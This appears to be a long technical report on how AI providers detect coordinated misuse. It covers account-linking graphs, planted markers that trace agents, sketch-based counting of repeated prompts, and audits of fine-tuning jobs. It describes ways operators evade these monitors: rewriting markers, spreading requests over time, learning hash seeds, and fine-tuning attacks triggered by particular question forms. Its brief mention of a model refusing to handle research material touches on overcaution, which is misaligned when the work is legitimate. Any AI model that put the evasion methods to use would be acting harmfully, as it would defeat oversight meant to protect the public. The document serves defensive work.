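*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to find such blocks among followers on Twitter and reviewers on shopping sites. It scores a group by adding up the weights of the lines inside it and dividing by the number of accounts and resources. Starting with the whole graph, it repeatedly removes whichever account or resource contributes least. It returns the highest-scoring group from any step, which always has at least half the best possible score.

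A line counts for less if many accounts share the resource. Its weight is 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of accounts connected to the resource. With natural logarithms, 100,000 accounts that share only one university address score about 0.09. Twenty accounts that all share the same five resources, which no other account uses, score about 1.24, so the smaller group stands out.

An operator can't lower the group's score by adding ordinary-looking activity, because the lines this activity adds lead outside the block and don't change the weights inside it. This protection doesn't help if the operator buys a new card and address for every account, because no dense block forms.

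On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible connections present. Hooi and colleagues sampled 125 accounts from each side. Of these, 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts looked fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended. The same was true of 25% of accounts in a comparison group with similar follower counts and 12% in a random group. This is good evidence that the block was unusual, but a poor basis for closing every account in it.

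Newer systems also use the meaning of what accounts write. The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes FraudSquad, which adds a language model's representation of each review to a graph of reviewers. This can connect accounts that post at the same time and use similar language without copying each other word for word.

### Planting a marker for an agent to read

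An AI agent can cause harm that its provider never sees, such as scamming someone by phone. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, May 2026) proposes using planted markers to link the agent's actions to its account.

An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker in something the agent will read. It records when the agent reads the marker and asks the provider to search its logs from around that time for sessions containing it. The provider then identifies the accounts behind those sessions.

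The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as an invented reference code. When operators weren't trying to hide, searches found every code planted in conversations and in the server responses sent to a hacking agent. But an operator can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose. Each of these is common on its own, so the authority secretly chooses a combination of five, and the provider looks for sessions containing at least three or four of them.

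| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Recall when the operator rewrites known types of marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

Rewriting worked very well in conversations, but it can damage the agent's work. In one set of hacking exercises, the agent solved 17% with rewriting, down from 39% without it.

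False matches are a problem even when nobody rewrites anything. If 10,000 innocent conversations are active during the search window, a 1.5% false positive rate produces 150 false matches. Adding a second marker at another time would reduce these to about two if the same accounts are active and the errors are independent.

The tests traced single sessions and did not link accounts. In principle, an agent that rotates between accounts could carry different markers into each one, which would link them. But if the agent uses a reseller, the search leads to the reseller's account. Markers also can't help when someone asks a model for dangerous information without sending an agent into the outside world.

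### When the link is wrong or means little

Accounts at an ordinary company can share almost all the same links as accounts in a campaign. A firm that gives each team its own account may use one card, one network and one prompt template, with everyone working the same hours. The provider could correctly conclude that one organisation pays for the accounts, but the people using them may know nothing about each other's requests. Customers of the same software product can also send identical instructions to a model because the product adds them automatically.

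Many people who run several accounts just want free credit. Okta found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses between June 2023 and July 2026 at one AI video company that offered a free trial. Linking these accounts might help stop fraud, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted dangerous help.

A reseller can mix many customers' requests in a single account and spread one customer's requests across several accounts. Poison Claude, a reseller that Okta investigated, pools accounts that hold free cloud credits and sends each customer's request through one of them. Its own status page showed 872 active users.

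SynchroTrap is a useful precedent for dealing with stolen API keys. Facebook undid a flagged account's actions only if they matched at least one action by each of the other accounts in the cluster, which helped protect the real owner's actions. An AI provider could likewise link individual keys, sessions or requests when an account seems to have more than one user.

### Merging accounts or keeping a probability

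SynchroTrap merges accounts completely once they pass the threshold, so two accounts with nothing in common can end up in the same cluster through a chain of others. This is fast, but one wrong link between an operator's 50 accounts and a company's 500 would put all 550 in one cluster.

Complete merging treats two accounts joined by a chain of links as certainly connected. The alternative is to keep a probability on each link. Suppose a chain of five links connects two accounts, each link is 80% likely to be right, and there is no other evidence. If the links are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

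Probabilities also let a provider use weak links without relying on them too much. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at four mildly suspicious requests, and one account has made three while another has made four. If there is a 17% chance that the same operator runs both, the first account's total becomes 3 + 0.17 × 4, or about 3.7, which is too low to raise an alarm. If the chance is 99.95%, the total is almost seven, which is high enough. This is only a rough rule, because the first account's operator has really made either three or seven of these requests, but it is better than ignoring the weak link or treating it as certain.

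Keeping probabilities takes more work. A system that scores each pair of accounts separately can produce estimates that contradict each other. If accounts A and B are 90% likely to share an operator, and so are B and C, then A and C must be at least 80% likely to share one, but the system might give them 5%. The probabilities also depend on accurate likelihood ratios, which are hard to estimate because providers know the true operator of few accounts.

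A sensible compromise is to merge accounts only when the provider has confirmed who runs them, for example because a company listed them as its own. For other links, the provider can store the probability that the same person or group runs the accounts, along with the reasons for that estimate, as far as privacy rules allow. If a suspicious network address turns out to belong to a university, the provider can then remove that evidence and recalculate, which is much harder once the accounts are merged.

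## Counting repeated patterns with sketches

Account linking works poorly for small campaigns and for operators who buy a new card and address for each account. But a provider can learn something without linking accounts, by counting how often each pattern appears across the whole platform. The pattern might be a prompt template (fixed text with a few details that change) or a fingerprint of a training file.

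In OpenAI's July case, counting by account gives about four requests per user, while counting by pattern gives about 8,000 requests a day. Spreading the same requests across more accounts lowers the count per account but not the count for the pattern. Adding unrelated requests doesn't lower the pattern's count either, because they have patterns of their own.

A large platform sees a huge number of different patterns, and network engineers have long had a similar problem with internet traffic. Their solution is a sketch, a small table that estimates counts in a large stream of events without storing them all. *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data* (Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou, 2009) reports that AT&T used algorithms of this general kind on internet traffic and Google used them on search queries. The closest precedent is probably *Scalable and Efficient Data Streaming Algorithms for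 Detecting Common Content* (2006), which describes a way, without collecting all the raw traffic in one place, to find the same content, such as a worm or spam, passing through many network links.

AI providers may already do something similar, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention sketches when they describe the campaigns they have faced. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, covers how the company investigates coordinated campaigns. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, OpenAI looks for connections in the features of requests and accounts, then acts against whole groups, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The design below is therefore borrowed from network monitoring, and no provider has confirmed using it.

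### Giving near-copies the same key

To count a pattern, the provider has to turn each request into a key, so that requests with the same pattern get the same key. The simplest key is a hash of the whole prompt. A hash function turns text into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same text. But changing one letter changes the number, so this method counts only exact copies.

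Locality-sensitive hashing makes similar items likely to get the same key. Andrei Broder published a version for text, MinHash, in 1997, and the AltaVista search engine used it to remove duplicate pages from its results. A provider could use it on prompts as follows:

1. Break the prompt into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Hash every run and keep only the smallest number.
3. Do this with ten different hash functions and join the ten smallest numbers into one key.

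The similarity, s, of two prompts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Each hash function is equally likely to give any of these runs the smallest number. If that run appears in both prompts, both keep the same number, and otherwise they keep different numbers. The chance of a match on one hash function is therefore s, and the chance of a match on all ten is s¹⁰.

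A 100-word prompt has 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle changes five runs, so the old and new versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of about 0.90. They have about a 35% chance of getting the same key. If the operator changes two words that are far apart, the similarity drops to 0.81 and the chance to 12%.

Engineers looking for similar documents get around this by giving each document several keys, each made with different hash functions, and checking for a match on any of them. With 20 keys, two prompts that differ by two words would match on at least one key 93% of the time, while two prompts with a similarity of 0.3 would do so about 0.01% of the time. Musco (2019), in *compsci 514*, a university algorithms course, teaches how to trade missed matches against false ones by adjusting the length and number of keys.

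Counting tolerates less variation between requests than comparing pairs does, because the requests must be counted under a single key. If an operator sends 8,000 requests, each with one word changed from the same template, on average only about 2,800 would get the template's key in any one set of keys. With two words changed, about 1,000 would.

Shorter keys match more of the variants but also more unrelated prompts. A key made from four numbers would match about 3,500 of the two-word variants. It would also match about 8,100 of every million prompts with a similarity of 0.3, compared with about six for a key made from ten numbers. I expect a provider would need to experiment with its own traffic to choose a key length.

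MinHash compares wording, so it fails once a language model has rewritten the whole prompt. SimHash, another method on Musco's course, can compare meaning. A language model first turns the prompt into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The provider treats these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, draws random planes through that space, and records which side of each plane the point is on. Prompts with similar meanings usually fall on the same sides and so get the same key. Like any matching by purpose, this produces more false matches between innocent customers.

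### How the count-min sketch works

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the count-min sketch, a grid of counters with w columns and d rows. Every counter starts at zero. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every key to one column.

- **Update:** when a request arrives, hash its key once for each row and add one to the counter in the chosen column.
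- **Query:** to estimate how often a key has appeared, look up its counter in every row and take the smallest.

There are far more keys than columns, so different keys often share a counter. Here is a small example with three rows, for a key that has really appeared five times:

| Row | Other keys sharing the counter | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One key, seen 40 times | 45 |
| 2 | None | 5 |
| 3 | Two keys, seen 3 and 9 times | 17 |

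The smallest counter is 5, which is correct. If another key seen twice had shared the counter in row 2, the estimate would have been 7.

The estimate is never too low. Each appearance of a key adds one to its counter in every row, and nothing subtracts from a counter, so even the smallest of the key's counters is at least the true count.

It can be too high, and the size of the grid limits by how much. Let N be the total number of requests, ε the error the provider will accept as a share of N, and δ the chance it will accept of a larger error. Cormode and Muthukrishnan use e/ε columns and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The estimate is then too high by more than εN with a probability of at most δ. The proof takes four steps:

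1. In any one row, the chance that another key shares our key's counter is at most 1/w, which is at most ε/e.
2. The other keys make up at most N requests, so on average they add at most εN/e to the counter.
3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/e chance of exceeding e times its average. The chance that the row is too high by more than εN is therefore at most 1/e.
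4. The estimate is the smallest counter, so it is too high by more than εN only if every row is. The rows' hash functions are independent, which makes the chance of this at most (1/e)ᵈ. With at least ln(1/δ) rows, that is no more than δ.

### How big the table needs to be

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day and chooses ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.001. The sketch needs 271,829 columns and 7 rows, which take up about 7.6 MB at four bytes per counter. Each estimate has at least a 99.9% chance of being too high by no more than 1,000.

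A pattern that appears 8,000 times would therefore get an estimate between 8,000 and 9,000, even if each account sent only four of those requests.

The exact dimensions aren't critical. *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private* (2025), a paper on counting without exposing individual users' data, gives a version with 2/ε columns. That version needs 200,000 columns and ten rows, or 8 MB, for the same guarantee.

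The actual error is usually much smaller than the guarantee. With 100 million requests spread over 271,829 columns, other keys add an average of about 368 to each counter, and a query returns the smallest of seven counters. If a few popular patterns make up half of the traffic, most counters contain none of them, and the other patterns add an average of only about 184. *Count-Min* (2018) calls the guarantee "extremely loose and of no practical use" for reporting the error of a particular query, and proposes estimating the error from the counters themselves.

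Conservative updates also reduce the error with little extra computation. The provider adds one only to whichever of a key's counters are currently smallest, because the others are already too high. The estimate still can't be too low, but the provider can no longer subtract old requests from the table. *A Formal Analysis of the Count-Min Sketch with Conservative Updates* (2022) finds that the remaining error depends on an item's popularity, which is not included in the standard guarantee.

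At this scale a provider could keep exact counts. Even if all 100 million requests had different keys, a table with eight bytes for each key and four for its count would take 1.2 GB plus some overhead, which fits on one ordinary server. Sketches become more useful when the provider needs many tables. With 20 MinHash keys per request, exact counting would take 20 tables, or 24 GB, while the 20 sketches would take 152 MB.

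Sketches are also easy to combine. If every data centre uses the same hash functions, the provider can add their grids counter by counter and get exactly the sketch it would have got by counting everything in one place.

### Repetition is not the same as a plan

If an operator splits a harmful task into 40 different requests, each has its own key and a true count of one, but the sketch might estimate that count as anything up to 1,001. Even if all 40 requests shared a key, a count of 40 would be too small to distinguish from the sketch's error, which could reach 1,000.

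The provider can reduce the error by counting fewer requests. If it counts only the 1% with a raised suspicion score, N falls to one million and the error bound falls to 10, while the table stays at 7.6 MB. A template that appears 40 times among those requests would get an estimate between 40 and 50, which is high enough to notice.

This helps only if the score selects the campaign's requests more often than ordinary ones. If it selects 1% of an operator's 8,000 requests, 80 remain against an error of 10, the same ratio as before. If it selects 20%, 1,600 remain and the ratio is 20 times higher.

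But no filter of this kind will detect the 40 different requests, and neither will a bigger table, because even an exact count would show each request only once. Sketches detect repetition, so they can't detect an operator who sends different requests and combines the answers. A low count is therefore no evidence that this isn't happening.

### Finding the heavy patterns

A count-min sketch stores only counters, not the patterns themselves, so the provider can estimate the count of a particular pattern but can't list the most common ones. A heavy hitter is an item that makes up more than a set share of a stream. If the provider sets that share at 0.005%, a heavy hitter is any pattern with more than 5,000 requests out of 100 million, and there can be at most 20,000 of them.

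Cormode and Muthukrishnan find heavy hitters by keeping a short list of keys beside the sketch. After each update, the provider looks up the estimate for the key that just arrived and adds the key to the list if the estimate is above the threshold. The provider doesn't need to check the other keys, because only the one that just arrived can newly cross the threshold. The threshold rises as the total grows, and the provider drops keys that fall below it.

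This list will include every heavy hitter, but it may also include false entries. Each query has a 0.1% chance of a large error, and the provider is now making 100 million queries a day. To be 99.9% sure that none of the day's estimates is too high by more than 1,000, the provider needs a sketch with 26 rows instead of seven, which takes up 28 MB. The list would then contain every pattern with more than 5,000 requests and, very probably, none with fewer than 4,000.

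A provider that has kept only sketches can still recover the heavy keys if it treats each key as a binary number and keeps one sketch for the first digit, another for the first two digits, and so on. If few requests have keys starting with 01, none of those keys can be heavy, so the provider can skip them all and search further only where the count is high. This takes up to 64 sketches for a 64-digit key, so the short list is usually better.

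Other algorithms store the keys directly. Misra-Gries (1982) keeps up to k − 1 keys with a count for each. A request with a stored key adds one to that key's count. If the key is new, the algorithm stores it when there is room, and otherwise lowers every stored count by one and ignores the request. Each round of lowering cancels k requests, so it can happen at most N/k times, and no count can be too low by more than N/k.

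SpaceSaving, from 2005, keeps counts for k keys. When the table is full, a new key replaces the key with the smallest count and starts at that count plus one. The stored counts always add up to N, the number of items processed, so the smallest count is at most N/k, and no count can be too high by more than that.

Count Sketch uses a grid of counters like count-min's, but another hash function gives each key a plus or minus sign in each row. Each time a key appears, the provider adds one to its counter in each row where its sign is plus and subtracts one where it is minus. To estimate the key's count, the provider multiplies each of these counters by the key's sign in that row and takes the median. Other keys that share a counter tend to cancel out instead of adding up.

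| Method | Stores keys | Direction of error | Memory for an error of at most 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra-Gries | Yes | Never too high | About 1.2 MB |
| SpaceSaving | Yes | Never too low for a stored key | About 1.2 MB |
| Count-min | No | Never too low | 7.6 MB, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error per query |
| Count Sketch | No | Either | Depends on how uneven the traffic is |

The memory for the two methods that store keys assumes 12 bytes per entry and leaves out the overhead of looking keys up.

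Count Sketch does particularly well when nearly all patterns are rare. If all 100 million requests had different keys, a Count Sketch counter in a grid with 271,829 columns would typically be off by about 19, compared with 368 for count-min. *Count-Min* also finds that Count Sketch does particularly well on streams with few heavy hitters and very many items, and that count-min is most effective when a few items dominate.

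For a single daily list of heavy patterns, SpaceSaving looks like the best choice because it is small, stores the keys and never exceeds its error bound. Count-min is better for looking up arbitrary patterns later or subtracting old traffic. Speed shouldn't decide the choice, since 100 million requests a day is only about 1,200 per second, and Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou found in 2009 that the best methods could process millions of items per second on cheap hardware.

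### Counting accounts as well as requests

A high count alone is weak evidence of coordination, because one company's customer-service software might send the same instructions five million times a day from a single account. The provider therefore also needs to know how many different accounts sent each pattern, which is harder because it must count each account only once per pattern.

HyperLogLog estimates the number of distinct accounts without storing a list of them. It hashes each account's identifier to a random-looking binary number. About half of these numbers start with at least one zero, a quarter with at least two, and one in 1,024 with at least ten. If the longest run of leading zeros so far is ten, the provider has probably seen about a thousand accounts. Repeated requests from the same account don't change the estimate, because its identifier always hashes to the same number.

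A single run of zeros gives a very unreliable estimate of the number of accounts, so HyperLogLog splits the accounts into many groups, records the longest run in each and combines the results. With 1.5 kB of memory, its typical error is about 2%, even for more than a billion accounts.

Giving each of 100 million patterns its own 1.5 kB sketch to count accounts would take 150 GB. Sketches for only the 20,000 most frequent patterns would take 30 MB, but the provider would start counting a pattern's accounts only once it became frequent, and would miss patterns that many accounts use once each.

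Venkataraman, Song and colleagues (2005), in *New Streaming Algorithms for Fast Detection of Superspreaders*, look for superspreaders, which are computers that contact unusually many others in a short time, as one infected with a worm might. Some produced less than 0.004% of the traffic, so a search for heavy hitters would probably have missed them. The same algorithms work on any stream of pairs, so an AI provider could pair each pattern with the account it came from to find patterns shared by unusually many accounts.

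The simpler algorithm hashes each account-pattern pair to a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the pair if the number is below a cutoff. A repeated pair always gets the same number, so an account can't enter the sample more than once for the same pattern, however many requests it sends. The provider then counts how many accounts each pattern has in the sample.

One example from Venkataraman and colleagues aims to report anything with at least 500 distinct partners and nothing with fewer than 250, with 95% probability in each case. Their formulas give a sample of about one pair in six and a reporting threshold of 62 sampled partners. A pattern from 2,000 accounts would have about 330 of them in the sample, while a pattern from 61 accounts could never trigger a report. One pair in six is still a lot to store, and they also describe a two-stage filter that usually needs less storage. *Joint Data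 Streaming and Sampling Techniques for Detection of Super Sources* (Zhao, Kumar and Xu, 2005) addresses the same problem on network links carrying 10 to 40 gigabits per second.

When many accounts send the same prompt, the provider can look for shared payment cards, addresses and timing within that group, which is much smaller than the whole platform. Two thousand accounts make about two million pairs to compare, while a million accounts make about 500 billion. A high count doesn't prove that there is a campaign, because strangers copy prompts from each other.

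### Harmless templates that everyone uses

Most of the most common patterns will be harmless, such as the instructions that coding tools add automatically. A pattern with 8,000 requests is easy to distinguish from the sketch's error, but thousands of legitimate patterns could be just as common.

Venkataraman and colleagues had a similar problem with busy web servers, which exchange traffic with many computers for legitimate reasons. They suggest identifying these servers early and keeping them on a separate list, since the servers change little from day to day. A provider could keep a similar list of well-known templates.

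It shouldn't ignore every request that contains a listed template, though, because an operator could then hide requests inside one. Removing the known text and making the key from whatever remains is safer. If thousands of accounts put the same unusual request into a popular coding tool's template, the request will still stand out.

Another approach is to look for changes in traffic. *What's new* (2005) describes algorithms for finding items whose traffic differs sharply between two periods, measured in absolute terms, in relative terms or against their usual variation. The choice of measure matters because an extra 8,000 requests would raise a template with five million a day by only 0.16%, but would be very conspicuous for a template that nobody had used before.

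To find patterns that have grown since yesterday, the provider can identify today's heavy patterns and look each one up in yesterday's count-min sketch. An operator's new template might show between 8,000 and 9,000 requests today and at most 1,000 yesterday. This is easier than subtracting yesterday's sketch from today's, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Some differences will be negative, so the provider has to use the median of the rows instead of the smallest counter. With 100 million requests on each day and completely different patterns, the error could be 6,000 in either direction, with up to an 18% chance of a larger one.

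Harmless templates can also appear suddenly, for example when a company launches a product. So a sudden increase is a reason to look at some of the requests, but not to close the accounts that sent them.

### Choosing a time window

A sketch that is never reset becomes less useful over time because its error grows with the total number of requests counted. After 30 days at 100 million requests a day, the same table has an error bound of 30,000, so a burst of 8,000 requests no longer stands out.

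The usual solution is to divide time into shorter periods, as several methods covered by Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou do. A provider could start a new sketch every hour, add the latest 24 together to cover the past day, and delete each one when it is no longer needed. This takes about 183 MB per set of keys.

Alternatively, the provider can keep a single sketch and halve every counter each night. A request then counts fully on the day it arrives, half the next day and a quarter the day after. This takes less memory, but the provider cannot tell whether a count of 8,000 came from 8,000 requests today or 16,000 yesterday.

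A patient operator can exploit any short window by spreading requests out. Sending 8,000 requests evenly over 30 days takes only about 267 a day, which is well within the daily error. To catch this, the provider would need a monthly sketch with a smaller ε. Keeping the error at 1,000 for three billion requests takes about 8.2 million columns and 228 MB. That much memory is practical, but many more harmless patterns reach 8,000 requests in a month than in a day, so the list would be much longer.

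### Operators who know how the counting works

The count-min guarantee depends on choosing the hash functions at random, independently of the keys. An operator who knows the functions can break the guarantee by choosing prompts that share counters.

An operator who sends prompts chosen to collide with other patterns can't hide a campaign from a count-min sketch, since extra requests only raise its estimates. The operator could, however, make an innocent pattern look heavily repeated by finding a colliding prompt for each of the seven rows and sending each prompt thousands of times. Many such false alarms might waste investigators' time or lead them to raise the threshold.

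Count Sketch is more exposed because its counters can go down as well as up. An operator who knew which patterns raise a counter and which lower it could send requests that cancel out the campaign's own count. Misra-Gries and SpaceSaving don't have this weakness, because their error bounds hold for any stream of requests, including one an operator has designed.

The standard precaution is to make the hash functions depend on a secret random number, or seed. Operators who don't know the seed can't work out which prompts will collide. They might still learn a little by watching which accounts the provider closes, so it makes sense to change the seed regularly. Sketches with different seeds can't be added together, so a provider using hourly sketches would have to keep the same seed for at least a full window.

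Secret seeds probably matter even more for MinHash than for the sketch. An operator who knew MinHash's hash functions could test variants of a prompt privately and send only those with different keys, often after changing just a word or two. The sketch would then count every request correctly, but under thousands of separate keys. Without the seed, the operator has to change much more of each prompt to be confident of getting a new key, though a language model can easily make those changes.

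## Checking fine-tuning jobs singly and together

Counting repeated patterns works best when an operator has to send a lot of traffic. An operator may need only one successful fine-tuning job, but each job gives the provider a training file and a finished model to examine. The provider can check a job when the customer uploads the data, when training finishes, and while people use the model. It can also compare jobs, which may reveal a campaign whose jobs each look acceptable alone.

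### Three checks on one job

Software scores the training examples for harmful content when a customer uploads them. Microsoft rejects a file containing content above a set severity. OpenAI's rejection message gives two possible reasons: too many examples break its policies, or the file is an attempt to make the model produce answers that break them. A customer quotes this message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and reports that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged none of the file's examples. OpenAI's upload check is therefore probably stricter or broader than the public tool.

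Harmful training data can look harmless, so this check will always miss some attacks. It can also flag harmless data. When Egler and colleagues ran the public tool on their datasets, it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset they used to train one of their harmless models, but nothing in most of the attack files. Rejecting files more readily would therefore have blocked HelpSteer before it blocked most of the attacks.

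After training, the provider tests the finished model. OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and illicit advice, and sets a separate pass mark for each. It also saves usable copies of the model from the last three passes over the data. A provider that does this needs to test every copy it releases.

Standard questions still miss much of the harmful behavior. In one of Egler and colleagues' audits, an attack model gave harmful answers to 84% of test questions in the form it had learned to respond to, but to only 10% otherwise. For another attack model, the figures were 31% and 0.7%.

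Some newer methods depend less on choosing the right test prompts. *CANARY* (2026) runs the same prompts through the model before and after training and compares its internal activity, without generating any answers. The idea is that harmful training changes this activity before it changes what the model writes. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the original and trained models' answers, and the probabilities they give to possible next words, on a fixed list of tasks. It can miss an attack aimed at a task that isn't on the list.

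Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can monitor prompts and answers as it would for any other model. The provider also knows what the customer trained the model to do, so it could look for traffic that doesn't fit. For example, a model trained on hotel bookings that mostly receives chemistry questions would be worth a closer look. This is only a suggestion, and many honest customers will also use a model for something they didn't train it on.

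### What the auditing agent does

Egler and colleagues' agent combines the first two checks. It is an ordinary language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions and a set of tools. The researchers didn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material.

The agent can use its tools in any order, but an audit might go like this:

1. Read some of the training examples, and get a summary of the whole file from a cheaper model.
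2. Form a guess about what the data might be teaching.
3. Test the guess by questioning the models from before and after training.
4. Run a benchmark of 330 harmful questions, either as written or in a form suggested by the training data.
5. Write a report with a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent can also write and run small programs, for example to convert questions into the right form.

The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks from six families and five harmless jobs, in over 1,400 audits. The harmless jobs trained models on general instructions, helpful answers, links between proteins and diseases, text in Kashmiri, and deliberately insecure code for teaching. The table gives the share of attack audits the agent caught at three false positive rates.

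| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the training data matters a lot, because the agent uses it to work out what to ask the models. An agent that could only question the models caught almost nothing.

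The full set of tools gave the headline detection rate of 56.2%, but I'm not convinced it's the best choice. Without the summary and programming tools, the agent's detection rate was 8.5 percentage points lower at a 1% false positive rate, but it still caught 45.3% of attacks with no false positives. A provider with many customers will probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, and 100 audits of harmless models are too few to measure a rate that low.

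### Which jobs the agent confused

Egler and colleagues published excerpts from one final report on each of the 13 models. Six attacks scored 9, one scored 8 and one scored 6. The harmless models scored 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6. The 56.2% result used a threshold of 9, so the two audits that gave attacks scores of 8 and 6 would have counted as misses.

The agent caught the attack that scored 6 less often overall than any other. On the standard benchmark, the model trained with this attack gave harmful answers to 4.33% of questions, slightly less than the 5.33% before training. The agent identified some worrying answers but judged that the original model might have the same weakness.

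The two harmless jobs that scored 6 had real problems. The protein model answered questions about biological weapons that the original refused, and the coding model wrote insecure code even for people who hadn't asked for it. In another audit, the agent gave the model trained on general instructions a harmful request in an unusual form. The original model recognised the request and refused, but the fine-tuned one answered.

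So some of these "false" alarms flagged models that were in fact dangerous, even though the customers weren't attackers. A provider may reasonably block such a model whoever trained it, but it shouldn't treat the customer as an attacker just because the model is dangerous.

The researchers ran ten audits of each job with only the training data and questions, then had another agent review the audits and investigate further. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, up from 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Each of these audits cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job, so ten audits and a review would probably be affordable.

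The researchers also tried and failed to distract the agent with material in the training data, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably be a better auditor.

### What comparing jobs adds

A provider that keeps the results of these checks can use them to look for similar jobs. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on hostile fine-tuning jobs from several accounts, so the last column lists the closest evidence.

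| What matches | Innocent explanation | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of a dataset | Public datasets and regular retraining | Finding near-copies of documents |
| A rejected file that returns on another account | A customer who changes accounts | Nothing close |
| Unusual training settings | A shared tutorial or software tool | Nothing close |
| Similar changes in refusals | Similar legitimate training | Comparing one model with its original |
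| One model used by many accounts | A company's staff or customers | Linking social media accounts that act on the same things |

Fingerprints like those used for prompts can find near-copies of datasets. Near-copies alone are weak evidence, since thousands of people train on the same public data. Companies also move their data between providers. Microsoft, for example, invited OpenAI's fine-tuning customers to bring their training data to its platform. If the providers compared fingerprints, any customer who did so would match.

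Seeing a rejected file again is more informative, but only if it comes from a different account. In its rejection message, Microsoft tells customers to fix the data and try again, so an honest customer should make a second attempt from the same account. The provider could keep a fingerprint of each rejected file and check new uploads from other accounts against it.

Most customers probably leave the training settings at their defaults, so two jobs both using the defaults doesn't suggest that they are linked. If both jobs use the same rare combination of settings, that could suggest that the same script submitted them, and would add a little to other evidence of a link.

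Changes in refusals could link jobs even if the operator had completely rewritten the dataset. The provider would ask every finished model the same questions, record which ones it answers that it refused before fine-tuning, and look for models with similar lists. This method has the same weakness as any set of standard questions.

In a more promising version, once the auditing agent finds a form of question that gets harmful answers from one model, the provider tries that form on every other recent model. Egler and colleagues didn't test a way to link jobs, but two of their attack files happened to share some examples, so their results give some idea of how well this might work. The same form of question got harmful answers from the models trained on these files 84% and 51% of the time, compared with 0% and about 5% for the original models. A provider would easily notice a difference this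 large.

If many accounts use one model, an operator may be sharing or selling access to it, but the provider would need to know what those accounts are using it for.

### Pooling weak scores

If a provider finds 20 similar jobs that each look slightly suspicious, it can combine their scores using Stouffer's method, a standard statistical technique.

The provider first converts each job's score to a z-score, which measures how unusual it is among ordinary jobs. A z-score of 0 is average. About 16% of ordinary jobs would score 1 or more, so z = 1 on its own is no reason to do anything. The provider then adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of the number of jobs:

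Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

The division is needed because a sum of random scores varies more as it gets longer. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √n. For 20 jobs at z = 1:

Z = 20 / √20 = 4.47

The chance of 20 ordinary jobs reaching this by luck is about one in 260,000. If the provider tested 50,000 clusters of ordinary jobs, it would expect about 0.2 false alarms.

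Unfortunately, the scores probably won't be independent, because near-copies of a file tend to get similar scores.

If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the sum is no longer 20 but 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2 = 96. The standard deviation is then √96, or about 9.8, and the result is much weaker:

Z = 20 / 9.8 = 2.04

A provider that wrongly assumed independence and set its alarm at 4.47 would expect 0.2 false alarms from 50,000 ordinary clusters. It would get about 1,000, because about 2% of ordinary clusters would reach that threshold.

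More jobs wouldn't help much. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million jobs at z = 1 would give a combined score of only 1/√0.2, or about 2.24. To do better, the provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as shared payment cards or a rejected file that moved between accounts.

The provider could estimate the correlation from clusters of jobs it knows are innocent, such as those from a company that retrains its model every week on slightly updated data. It should also decide how to group jobs before looking at their scores, because trying several groupings and keeping the most suspicious one would produce more false alarms than these calculations suggest.

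Pooling can also hide a serious case. If one job in the cluster has z = 5 and the other 19 are average, the combined score is only 5/√20, or about 1.1. So the provider should keep its alarm for individual jobs and use pooling as an additional check.

### Why the baseline has to be ordinary fine-tuning

These checks depend on what the provider counts as normal. The original model is the natural baseline for finding what training changed, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. According to its published report, the model trained on general instructions gave harmful answers to 7.33% of benchmark questions, up from 5.33% before training. The agent attributed the increase to borderline questions and gave the model a risk score of only 2.

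*Localize-and-Detect* has the same problem. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, and the paper reports that those changes were hard to tell apart from the effects of an attack.

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning raises the share of harmful answers by two percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of two points. A typical harmless job should have z = 0. If the provider instead assumes an average increase of zero, the same job has z = 1.

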